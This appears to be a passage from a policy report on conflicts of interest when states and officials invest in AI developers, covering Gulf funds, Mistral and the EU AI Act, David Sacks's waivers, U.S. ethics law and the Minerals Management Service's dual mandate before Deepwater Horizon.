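None of these funds has announced a seat on a lab's board, and their shares would not entitle them to one. The founders and the Trust choose Anthropic's directors, the Foundation chooses OpenAI's, and Musk controls SpaceX.

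### Influence without oversight

The Gulf states can regulate what an AI company does on their own territory, such as running a data centre or selling a chatbot to residents, but not whether an American lab releases a model in the United States. Singapore comes closer to being an overseer. Its government designated a university research centre as its AI safety institute in 2024, and the institute has joined other countries' institutes in testing models. The government owns part of Anthropic and also funds a body that might test Anthropic's models. This conflict of interest is mild, because the institute cannot block a release and other countries' testers can check its results.

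Abu Dhabi's influence comes largely from what it can offer the labs besides money. Hancock describes Stargate UAE, a data centre that G42 is building with OpenAI and other partners, as part of a campus that could eventually supply five gigawatts of computing power at a cost of about $30 billion. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42. OpenAI would have good reason to listen to a shareholder that was also building its data centres, even if the shares carried no votes.

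MGX would probably not use that influence to oppose a delay at a single lab, because it has also invested in that lab's rivals. In the hypothetical example of the delayed model, an investor that owned 1% of only the developer would lose $100 million. If it also owned 1% of each competitor, it would regain $90 million from the business they picked up.

A rule that slowed every lab at once would be much worse for MGX. The UAE wants AI to contribute 40% of its economic output by 2031, so it would have reason to oppose such a rule even without the shares. It has no vote on American law, but it would have a say in an international treaty on AI, and its stakes in the labs would then be a conflict of interest.

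### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message obtained by WIRED in July 2025 that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators", as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* recounts. Anthropic had until then been wary of Gulf money. In 2024, citing national security, it had ruled out Saudi buyers for the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling.

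His main reason was competition. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He would have preferred that no lab take the money, but the other labs were already taking it. He wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

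Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving that government control over AI. He still opposed building the largest data centres in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government could use the computing power for military advantage. An investor with a purely financial stake could not do this.

Amodei also saw that the distinction might not last. An investor who might contribute to the next round has what he called "soft power", since a company that expects to need more money will hesitate to refuse a request. He worried that the largest investments might come with conditions, so he proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without them and refusing any that investors asked for.

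The developer would then be like an evaluator who hopes to be hired again. Amodei's plan depended on Anthropic being willing to turn down billions of dollars, and outsiders cannot tell whether any fund has tested that willingness. QIA invested two months after the memo leaked, and MGX helped lead a $30 billion round the following February.

There is no public evidence that either fund has asked Anthropic to weaken its safety work. According to Varghese, MGX said its later investment would support safety research. Anthropic has also been less dependent on the Gulf since its listing, which raised money from many other investors, although MGX bought shares in that sale too.

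### Bpifrance, Mistral and the AI Act

In 2023 the French state owned part of Mistral, a Paris developer of AI models, through Bpifrance, a public investment bank. At the same time, France was negotiating the European Union's AI Act, which would set rules for Mistral's products. The economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, was responsible for the state's interest in Bpifrance. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, worked under Le Maire and spoke for France on the Act.

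Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised Mistral from its founding and paid less than €200 for shares that the magazine *Capital* later valued at more than €20 million.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | O leaves the government |
| April 2023 | Mistral's three founders start the company |
| 13 June 2023 | Mistral announces €105 million from investors including Bpifrance |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes for binding rules on general-purpose models |
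| 30 June 2023 | More than 150 executives attack the draft act in an open letter that O helped to organise |
| September 2023 | The French government appoints O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a committee on generative AI |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy propose codes of conduct for these models, with no penalties at first |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on binding rules, with extra duties for the most powerful models and exemptions for some open ones |
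| 11 December 2023 | Mistral announces a further €385 million of investment |

Mensch argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying models, which he compared to programming languages. O warned that the act could kill Mistral. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner in charge of the act, replied that Mistral was defending its business and not the public interest. After the December agreement, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

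The sequence does not prove that the shares changed French policy, although it looks suspicious. Macron had promoted French technology companies since he took office in 2017. Mistral was the country's best hope of competing with the American labs, so ministers had reason to want light rules for it even if Bpifrance had never invested. The state's financial interest was also small. Mistral was worth roughly €240 million after its first round, and Bpifrance was one of many investors, whereas the French government spends more than a billion euros a day.

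Germany and Italy took the same position without owning any of Mistral. Germany had its own AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha, but that company's main backers were private firms such as Bosch and SAP. Italy had no comparable company. Their position suggests that a government could oppose the rules for reasons of industrial policy alone.

O's holding was a more serious conflict in one respect, because €20 million would matter a great deal to almost any individual. But he was no longer a minister and could not decide the French position. France's transparency authority had also told him not to lobby his former colleagues for three years after he left office, though the government could still seek his advice, and did so when it put him on the committee.

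Mistral and its allies openly tried to weaken the act, so they had the intent that Carpenter and Moss require for regulatory capture. A critic would still have to show that the public interest required stricter rules and that the lobbying, rather than Macron's existing views, changed France's position. Even then, the lobbying might have worked as well if Bpifrance had held no stake. To show that the stake itself mattered, a critic would need something like a ministry memo that weighed the act's effect on Bpifrance's investment.

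In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the act, complained that Mistral, after persuading governments to protect it as a European champion, was now tied to a large American company. The investment was small, but the deal weakened the argument that lighter rules for Mistral would make Europe more independent.

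France's Bpifrance invested in Mistral again in 2025, in a round that valued the company at €11.7 billion. Varghese reports that Bpifrance, MGX and Mistral are also planning a group of data centres with up to three gigawatts of computing capacity, to which Mistral will have priority access. The European Commission, not France, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as Mistral's. But France will vote on any changes to the act, and it now has more to lose if they make the rules stricter.

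### Britain's fund and its testing institute

The British government set up both its AI investor, Sovereign AI, and its AI tester, the AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Sovereign AI has up to £500 million to support British AI companies and research. The institute examines leading models for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

In February 2025 DSIT announced that the AI Safety Institute would get a new name and focus more on security. In the same announcement, it described an agreement with Anthropic to use the company's models in public services, and credited the agreement to its new Sovereign AI unit. The unit was therefore seeking to work with a company whose models the institute, also part of DSIT, was testing.

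Sovereign AI's early spending created little conflict of interest. Its first large award, in June 2025, was £8 million for OpenBind, a research project that collects data on how drugs attach to proteins. Neither that award nor the agreement with Anthropic gave DSIT shares in a company whose models the institute tests.

The two bodies have different leaders and do different work. Sovereign AI's first chair, James Wise, is a partner at the investment firm Balderton Capital, while technical researchers run much of the institute. But both answer to the same secretary of state, and no law makes the institute independent. It relies on developers' cooperation for early access to their models and cannot block a release. A minister who disliked a test result could therefore pressure the testers more easily than a regulator with its own powers could be pressured.

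Confidential information is another problem. The institute learns about weaknesses in unreleased models, and knowing about them would help anyone deciding whether to invest in a developer or one of its rivals. DSIT could bar the institute's staff from sharing such findings with the fund, and record every contact between the two bodies. It would be harder to keep the findings from the minister, who is responsible for both the institute and the fund.

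### Norway's wealth fund

Norway has one of the most elaborate systems for separating a state's investments from its other duties. Its Government Pension Fund Global, worth more than $2 trillion, invests the country's oil and gas income. Parliament and the finance ministry set the rules, and a branch of the central bank chooses the investments.

Under those rules, the fund may invest only outside Norway, so Norwegian regulators do not supervise most of the companies it invests in. With a few exceptions, it may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company. This limits the fund's power over a company more than its financial stake, since 10% of Anthropic, for example, would have been worth about $150 billion at the offer price. In practice, the fund owns about 1.5% of the average listed company. The same share of Anthropic would be worth $22.5 billion, roughly 1% of the fund,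 so even a sharp fall in the price would hardly affect Norway's wealth.

In 2023 Norway's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using people's personal data for some kinds of targeted advertising, and fined the company one million kroner, about $100,000, for each day it failed to comply. The fund owned billions of dollars' worth of Meta shares at the time. But this was an easy test of the regulator's independence. If the fund owned 1% of Meta, its share of the fine would have been only $1,000 a day, and a Norwegian order was unlikely to move the share price much.

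The fund also has a Council on Ethics, whose five members investigate whether companies contribute to abuses such as serious human rights violations. The council can recommend that the fund sell its shares in a company, but the central bank decides. The council normally publishes its reasons, so the public can see when the bank rejects its advice.

Parliament voted in November 2025 to suspend this process while a commission reviewed the ethical rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their business with Israel. Those companies were among the fund's largest investments, and without them it could no longer have tracked the world's stock markets closely. Norway had followed the council's advice on many smaller companies, but it changed the process when following that advice could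 have become very expensive.

### The Santiago Principles and the OECD guidelines

Norway's rules bind only its own fund. The closest thing to an international standard is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary principles agreed on in 2008 by a group of states with sovereign wealth funds, including Norway, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. Saudi Arabia was an observer. The principles were partly meant to reassure Western governments, which had feared that foreign states would use their funds for political ends.

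Under the principles, a fund's managers should work independently of the government, within a strategy that the fund's owner sets. The fund should invest for financial return and disclose any other aims that affect its decisions. It should not use inside information or improper influence from its government to compete with private investors. In Britain, the principle on inside information would apply if Sovereign AI used the institute's confidential test results to choose its investments, although Sovereign AI is not a typical sovereign wealth fund.

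The principles have no penalties, and members of the forum that promotes them publish assessments of their own compliance. The principles deal mainly with how a fund behaves as an investor, so a government could follow most of them and still be lenient with a lab its fund had invested in.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, addresses that problem in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises, first issued in 2005 and last revised in 2024. The OECD recommends that governments clearly separate their role as owners from their other roles, especially market regulation. One way is to have one ministry or agency manage the state's shares while another body, with its own leadership and legal powers, regulates the industry.

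The guidelines are recommendations, and OECD members such as France, Britain, Norway and the United States promise only to take them seriously. The UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are not members. The guidelines are meant for companies that a state controls, so they don't cover GIC's 1% of Anthropic or Bpifrance's shares in Mistral, and they probably wouldn't cover a 5% American stake in OpenAI. A government could still apply the same rule to its smaller holdings. Britain, for instance, could move Sovereign AI to another department, or give the institute a legal status that the minister responsible for the fund could not change alone.

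## Officials who own shares in the firms they regulate

When an official personally owns shares in a company they regulate, the usual remedy is for the official to give up the shares or withdraw from decisions about the company. This is because one person cannot separate the roles of owner and regulator the way a government can by assigning them to different ministries.

### The American criminal law

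In the United States, a criminal statute (18 U.S.C. 208) forbids executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The text reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* counts giving advice as taking part, so an employee who only advises on a decision can break the law. The statute does not apply to the president, the vice president or members of Congress.

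The law also counts the interests of an official's spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer, according to PocketLaw's copy of the statute. It treats the interests of any organisation with which the official is negotiating a job the same way. A government tester who was discussing a post at an AI lab would have to stay out of that lab's tests, even if they owned no shares in it.

Under the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), officials must step aside only if a matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. It must also be a "particular matter", meaning one that affects specific people or a distinct group such as an industry. Safety standards for trucks qualify, but a change in how all businesses calculate depreciation for tax does not. A rule requiring leading AI labs to test their models would probably qualify too,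 while a plan to train more engineers probably would not.

Full-time officials who must sell their shares can postpone the tax on their gains by reinvesting in government bonds or diversified funds. The regulations also exempt most diversified funds and small holdings of listed shares. An official may own up to $15,000 of shares in a company and still work on a case involving it. For a rule that affects a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total.

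A waiver lets the official keep a larger holding and still take part. The official must first disclose the interest in full, and whoever appointed the official must find in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. For members of advisory committees, the person who appointed them needs to certify only that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, according to The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *18 U.S.C. § 208*.

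Blind trusts are less useful than their name suggests because officials know which assets they put in. An independent trustee manages the assets and does not tell the official what the trust buys. Under the federal rules, the original shares still count as the official's own until the trustee reports having sold them. If a trust holds start-up shares that nobody wants to buy, the official could still know its contents years later.

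Violating section 208 can lead to a year in prison, or five if the violation was wilful. Prosecutors seldom use the law. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from TRAC, a group that tracks federal law enforcement, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026, though the figures for that year were incomplete. Compliance depends mostly on ethics officers who review officials' disclosures and tell them what to sell.

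### Agencies that ban ownership

Some agencies ban officials from owning certain shares at all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, publishes a list of companies whose shares its commissioners and many of its staff may not own. The ban extends to their spouses and minor children, and it applies even to holdings small enough to be exempt under section 208. An NRC engineer with $10,000 of shares in a reactor's owner could inspect that reactor under section 208, but the NRC's own rule requires the engineer to sell the shares if the ban covers their post.

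The ban is a small burden on engineers, because they can invest in thousands of other companies. It also means the agency doesn't have to decide whether each inspection might move a share price. A similar rule would suit the staff of the government's AI testing centre, although the list of banned shares would have to include Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, whose shares are among the most widely held in the world. Staff could still own them through broad index funds.

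A ban would be harder on people from the AI industry, since start-up employees often hold much of their wealth in shares they cannot easily sell. The same is true of venture capitalists, who invest in start-ups.

### David Sacks's waivers

The venture capitalist David Sacks became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He helped write the policies that decided whether anyone could approve or stop an AI model, though he could not do so himself. He was a "special government employee", a status for temporary advisers who work no more than 130 days a year. It allowed him to remain a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded. Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington, which would reach the 130-day limit if he worked half of a year's 260 weekdays.

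The White House gave David Sacks two conflict-of-interest waivers in March 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. It posted the AI waiver online in June, when Axios (2025) reported that he was selling his stakes in companies that build AI models and in the largest data-centre operators.

| | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sold or being sold | More than $200m by Sacks and Craft, of which at least $85m was his | Shares in Meta, Amazon, xAI and others; amounts undisclosed |
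| Kept, by the White House's account | Shares in private crypto companies, under 3.8% of his investment assets | 11 "A.I. Interests", plus software and hardware companies |
| Kept, by The New York Times' count | 20 investments | 449 investments with ties to AI |

The White House acknowledged that Sacks would be able to affect the value of his own crypto investments, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). It reasoned that the investments were such a small share of his assets that they were unlikely to affect his work, which is the statute's test. That share is a sensible measure, but Sacks is a billionaire, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. If his investment assets came to $1 billion, 3.8% of them would be $38 million, 760 times the $50,000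 that an ordinary official may keep without a waiver while writing rules for an industry.

The White House also said that Sacks had sold, or started to sell, over 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict. But *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, 2025) counted 449 AI investments. Much of the difference comes from what each counted as an AI company. The waiver classed 438 of the 449 as software or hardware makers, and stated that many of the software companies did not yet use AI "in their core business in any material way". The Times counted them because they advertised AI products or services.

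Neither method is very good. Almost every software company advertised AI by 2025, so the Times' total must include some that a change in AI policy would hardly affect. Forty-one had AI in their names, which is probably closer to the number that would be meaningfully affected. But the White House conceded that many of the others were likely to use AI in future, and a start-up's value depends almost entirely on its future. How much money Sacks has in the companies also matters more than how many there are, but his public filings don't include that amount or the dates when he sold the rest.

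Sacks replied on his podcast that the job had cost him money and that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". This is plausible, because the shares he sold may well have risen since, and special government employees do not qualify for the tax deferral that full-time officials get. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. But according to Warren's letter, the crypto waiver stated only that the White House had consulted the office, and that the decision was the White House's own. Trump had dismissed the office's director shortly before.

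Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. She objected that they lacked rigorous analysis and covered far too much. A waiver is somewhat like a pardon because it makes legal what would otherwise be a crime. Congress allowed waivers but presumably expected the person granting one to be somewhat independent of the recipient, whereas here both worked for the same president.

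### Policies and holdings

Sacks pushed to remove limits on AI chip exports, and in May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, most of them from Nvidia. The Times reported that the number alarmed some White House officials, who feared that China would get access to the chips. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that none of his holdings benefited from the deal. The Times argued that spreading Nvidia's chips would help his investments by expanding the AI industry. Even if that is right, section 208 probably doesn't cover effects that reach a start-up only indirectly, through the growth of its whole industry.

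The link between policy and investment was more direct in crypto. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to stay worth one dollar. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, which provides services to stablecoin issuers. That stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. After the vote, BitGo announced that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. Hoffman replied that the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. Both statements can be true, since a law can help a whole industry without naming any one company.

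None of this shows that the money changed Sacks's advice. He had invested in technology companies for years, presumably because he believed in them, and he would probably have favoured light regulation even if he had sold everything. Steve Bannon, one of his fiercest critics, told NPR that he had a bigger problem with Sacks's "judgment" than with the conflicts. Selling his holdings would not have answered that objection, although it would have made his advice easier to take at face value.

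### The 90-day review

Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026 after using up his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. His days of service were not consecutive, according to The Daily Signal. In September 2025, Democratic lawmakers had asked whether he had already exceeded the limit on such service (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang.

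Two months later, Trump was due to sign an order letting labs voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release, so that officials could look for security flaws. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks telephoned the president that morning, and that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Sacks reportedly passed on fears that the voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and let China catch up. On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day review. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

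Craft's investments gave Sacks a weak reason to prefer 30 days, because start-ups that build products on the labs' models would gain from getting those models sooner. At least two of the labs that would have had to wait, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they favoured the order, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune named Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk as leaders of the effort to stop the order. Zuckerberg had a much larger and more direct interest than Sacks, because most of his wealth is in Meta, which develops AI models.

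Section 208 may not have applied to these calls. It covers what people do as government employees, and a council member who phones the president as a private citizen or as a company's chief executive is not obviously acting as a government employee.

### How common such holdings are

In 2022, The Wall Street Journal carried out the largest review of officials' investments. Its reporters collected more than 31,000 disclosure forms that about 12,000 senior federal employees filed for 2016 to 2021. More than 2,600 of these officials, over a fifth, owned or traded shares in companies while those companies were lobbying their agencies. More than 60 officials at five agencies traded a company's shares shortly before their agency announced an enforcement action against it.

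Most of these holdings were legal. A large agency deals with hundreds of companies, and an official who owns shares in one may never work on anything that concerns it. The review therefore shows how many officials could have a conflict, which is more than the number who made a decision while having one.

It is hard to find out whether owning shares changes officials' decisions. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had broken the law by hearing 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. About two thirds of their rulings on contested motions favoured the side in which they had an interest. This does not show that the shares influenced the rulings, because the Journal did not compare these judges with judges who owned no shares, and large companies with good lawyers win many motions anyway. Some of the judges also said they had not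 known what their brokers had bought, in which case the shares could not have affected their rulings.

In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Ahmed Tahoun compared the shares that members of Congress owned with the companies that gave to their campaigns and the government contracts those companies won. Companies whose donations favored members who owned their shares received more contracts. When members sold their shares, the companies tended to stop donating and to lose contracts. The evidence from these sales is better because it follows the same companies over time, but members might also have sold because they expected a company to lose its contracts. Legislators are also not subject to section 208 or to an agency's ethics officers, so the result may not carry over to a safety regulator.

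### Disclosure

The easiest remedy is to let officials keep their shares but require them to disclose them publicly. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who also ran the experiment on buyers' and sellers' agents, tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of coins in several jars after seeing each jar briefly from a distance. The students earned more for accurate estimates, and each received advice from another student who had studied the jar up close.

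Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested $20.16 if the estimator did not know about this incentive and $24.16 if the researchers disclosed it. Disclosure made estimators more sceptical, and they went about $6 below the advice instead of $3.35. But the advice had risen by $4, so their estimates still rose from $16.81 to $18.14. Disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the estimators' earnings.

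The researchers suggested that some advisers exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount what they said. Others may have felt that a warning had freed them from the duty to be fair.

Students who are strangers to each other have no careers to protect, and later experiments found that this affects how disclosure works. When Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt (2010) let advisers build a reputation over repeated rounds, disclosure no longer had the same harmful effect. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first.

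Disclosure therefore probably helps most before officials take the job, when the prospect of publicity may persuade them to sell their shares. It helps less once they have decided to keep them. A president advised by an investor can discount the advice but, like the estimators, has no good way of knowing by how much. Sacks's filings made this even harder to judge because they omitted the value of the holdings he kept.

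### When recusal works

An official with shares in one company can usually hand that company's case to a colleague, with little loss to the public. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (July 2026) reported that the Trump administration had allowed an SEC investigator to hold stock in companies under investigation. That waiver is harder to defend than it may look. If anyone else at the SEC could do the work, reassigning the cases would have removed the conflict without making the investigator sell anything.

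Recusal rules out more of an official's work when the companies compete. Paul Christiano gave up evaluating any lab's models for the government, but he could still advise it on other subjects. Sacks was responsible for AI policy as a whole and had investments across most of the technology industry, so recusing himself from every matter that might affect them would have left him with almost no work. The White House said he did recuse himself until he had either sold the conflicting investments or received waivers, which let him take part.

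For a post as broad as Sacks's, the conflict has to be settled before the appointment. The government could require candidates to sell their stakes, as the NRC does with its staff, and extend the tax deferral to temporary advisers to make selling less costly. Candidates who could not sell might take a narrower role or advise openly from outside government. Sacks told Trump's team that he would join only if he could keep working at Craft, so such a rule would probably have kept him out of the White House, though he could still have advised it informally.

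## Agencies that earned from or promoted the industry they policed

An official cannot remove a conflict of interest by selling shares if the conflict is part of the job. Two American agencies had a dual mandate, a legal duty to police an industry's safety while also promoting the industry or earning money from it. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear power and licensed reactors. The government eventually split both agencies, but the Commerce Department now has a similar mix of roles in chips and AI.

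### A landlord that inspected its tenants

MMS was created in 1982 because the US Geological Survey was failing to collect all the oil royalties owed to the government. An independent panel had accused the Survey of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Interior Secretary James Watt gave the new agency responsibility for royalty collection, offshore leasing and safety, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. Hardly anyone objected at the time to combining revenue collection with safety. By its last years MMS had about 1,600 employees and collected roughly $13 billion a year from drilling and mining on public land and seabed.

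Nearly all of this money went to the Treasury, the states and Native American tribes. MMS could use some of the rent from offshore leases for its own budget, but its officials earned nothing from royalties. The financial stake belonged to the government as a whole, so any pressure it created would have reached inspectors mainly through Congress, the White House and the agency's own managers.

A safety delay also costs the government, as landlord, only the interest on its royalties, because the oil stays in the ground until drilling resumes. If inspectors hold up for three months a well that will eventually pay $1 billion in royalties, the government loses about $12 million at 5% interest. An AI developer that pauses for three months, by contrast, may permanently lose customers to a rival. However, oil companies also pay the government a lump sum when they win a lease, and a politician who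 needs money for this year's budget will care whether the lease sale happens on time. The need for revenue therefore probably put more pressure on officials to sell leases and issue permits than to avoid shutting an unsafe rig for a few days.

### Inspectors, deadlines and delayed rules

The fullest official account is the January 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama created after the 2010 spill. It concluded that politicians' demand for lease revenue and the industry's demand for access and quick permits had together often pushed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to put development ahead of safety.

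MMS had too few people for its safety work. Over twenty years, its budget for leasing and regulation shrank or stayed flat while deepwater oil production in the Gulf of Mexico boomed. In 2010, the OCS Safety Oversight Board, an Interior Department panel, counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. On the Pacific coast, five inspectors covered 23 facilities. *A New Horizon* (2010), by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, also described inspectors with too many sites and too little training.

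The remaining staff had reasons to hurry. By law they had 30 days to decide on a company's exploration plan, and the Board found that some employees' performance plans and cash awards depended on meeting deadlines for leasing or approvals. These awards were closer to a personal financial stake than the royalties were. An engineer who sent a weak plan back for more work might miss a deadline and lose a bonus.

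MMS was also slow to adopt some important safety rules. In the early 1990s it began working with the industry on safety management systems, in which a company identifies the hazards of its operations and plans how to control them. MMS tried under several administrations to make these systems compulsory, but the industry objected, and the rule came only after the disaster. MMS separately proposed making companies report more accidents and near misses, but dropped the proposal after the White House's budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much.

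These two rules are weak evidence that royalties corrupted the agency. Companies opposed them because of the cost of compliance, and would have opposed them even if the government had earned nothing from oil. The National Commission's evidence on staffing is more relevant to the influence of money, since Congress spent little on policing an industry that brought in billions. But spending may have been low simply because politicians stopped worrying about offshore drilling after many years without a major spill.

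### Misconduct in the royalty office

MMS had a bad reputation before the spill, largely because of a scandal in a group of about 50 employees who had no role in inspecting rigs. They ran the Royalty in Kind programme, which took the government's share as oil or gas instead of cash, then sold it. The Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of Gregory W. Smith* (2008), one of several reports on the group, concerned the programme's director. According to Carrigan's summary of the reports, nine of the 19 accused employees had accepted large numbers of gifts, including trips and event tickets, and two had sexual relationships with people in the industry.

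This was personal misconduct that could have happened in an agency with no safety duties. If it affected anything, it probably cost the government money, since the employees were accepting gifts from companies they did business with on its behalf. A conflict between revenue and safety would instead have led them to bargain hard with the oil companies and neglect safety on the rigs.

A separate case involved safety inspectors at MMS's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. In *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General reported that inspectors there had accepted gifts from oil and gas production companies, all before 2007. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. The criminal law on officials' financial interests covers this kind of conflict, and separating royalty collection from safety regulation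 would not have prevented it.

### What MMS failed to stop

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded aboard the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf, more than 40 times as much as drilling in federal waters had spilled from 1975 to 2009. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service because its missions conflicted. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) observed that this implied separate agencies would have made the accident less likely.

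Honigsberg (2011) writes in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) issued deepwater permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft rules that suited them.

The National Commission traced the blowout itself to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that raised the risk, at least seven of which saved time on a rig that was costing BP about $1 million a day. MMS had approved just one of the nine, the decision to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, much deeper than usual. Its regulations did not require the pressure test whose results the crew misread before the explosion.

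A regulator with no interest in revenue might not have rejected the deep plug either. Rejecting it required understanding why it was dangerous, and MMS relied heavily on the industry for that kind of knowledge. SEJ's *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*, a summary of a press report, gives the example of a rule on controlling pressure in deepwater wells, which MMS finalised two weeks after the blowout. The industry's trade group had written the text, as it had for dozens of earlier rules. MMS received two comments, one of them from BP, and both were favourable.

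### Whether the royalties were to blame

Carrigan doubts the official explanation altogether. The employees who collected royalties worked in Colorado, far from the offshore staff in the Gulf, and the two groups cooperated so badly that they had trouble sharing the production data needed to calculate what companies owed. The royalty collectors were therefore unlikely to be pressing the offshore staff to regulate rigs leniently.

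Carrigan also shows that Congress wanted drilling for its own reasons. MMS employees testified at 22 congressional hearings on offshore regulation from 1982 to 1995, but at only one from 1996 to 2009, and that one was mostly about drilling on land. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases to encourage exploration, although companies still paid for the leases themselves. It probably wouldn't have done so if the government had cared mainly about royalties. By March 2010 the public agreed with Congress. Gallup found that Americans who prioritized energy production outnumbered those who prioritized protecting the environment by seven percentage points.

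This is a strong argument against blaming the royalty collectors. It is a weaker argument against blaming the dual mandate, because leasing and safety staff worked closely together in the Gulf, under managers who had to meet schedules for both. The National Commission knew that revenue collection had its own division, and still thought that combining the missions had confused the agency's goals. MMS could therefore have neglected safety to promote drilling even if no one was thinking about royalties.

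*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that American agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they more often had to take conflicting attitudes toward the same people or companies. Related work by Carrigan used the government's own ratings of nearly every federal programme from 2002 to 2008, according to the Cato Institute. The ratings measure how well programmes met their goals, not whether regulators were strict enough, so they cannot show that a dual mandate causes accidents. The comparison also includes agencies that earn nothing from the industries they deal with.

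### Three bodies, then two

The break-up took until October 2011. Royalty collection was easy to separate because it already worked independently. Leasing and safety were harder to separate, and they stayed separate for less than fifteen years.

| Task | Until 2010 | From 2011 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect royalties | MMS | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
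| Lease the seabed | MMS | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Enforce safety and environmental rules | MMS | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Marine Minerals Administration |

The safety bureau gained its own director and budget. But *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found difficulties in putting the new requirements into practice. Carrigan uses the same audit to show that daily work had changed little. The leasing and safety bureaus shared a computer system and an office building in New Orleans, and officials had identified 49 ways in which the bureaus depended on each other. One official said that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Four years later, another GAO audit concluded that the safety bureau had not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its oversight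 and still relied on pre-spill procedures to investigate accidents.

Some things improved after 2010, though mostly because of new rules and more money. Companies now had to have safety management systems, which MMS had failed to require, and get independent checks of their well designs. The Obama administration asked for an extra $91 million for 2011, partly for the break-up of MMS and partly for safety. Officials could have done most of this within MMS. Because the reforms coincided with the break-up, nobody can tell how much the new structure made drilling safer.

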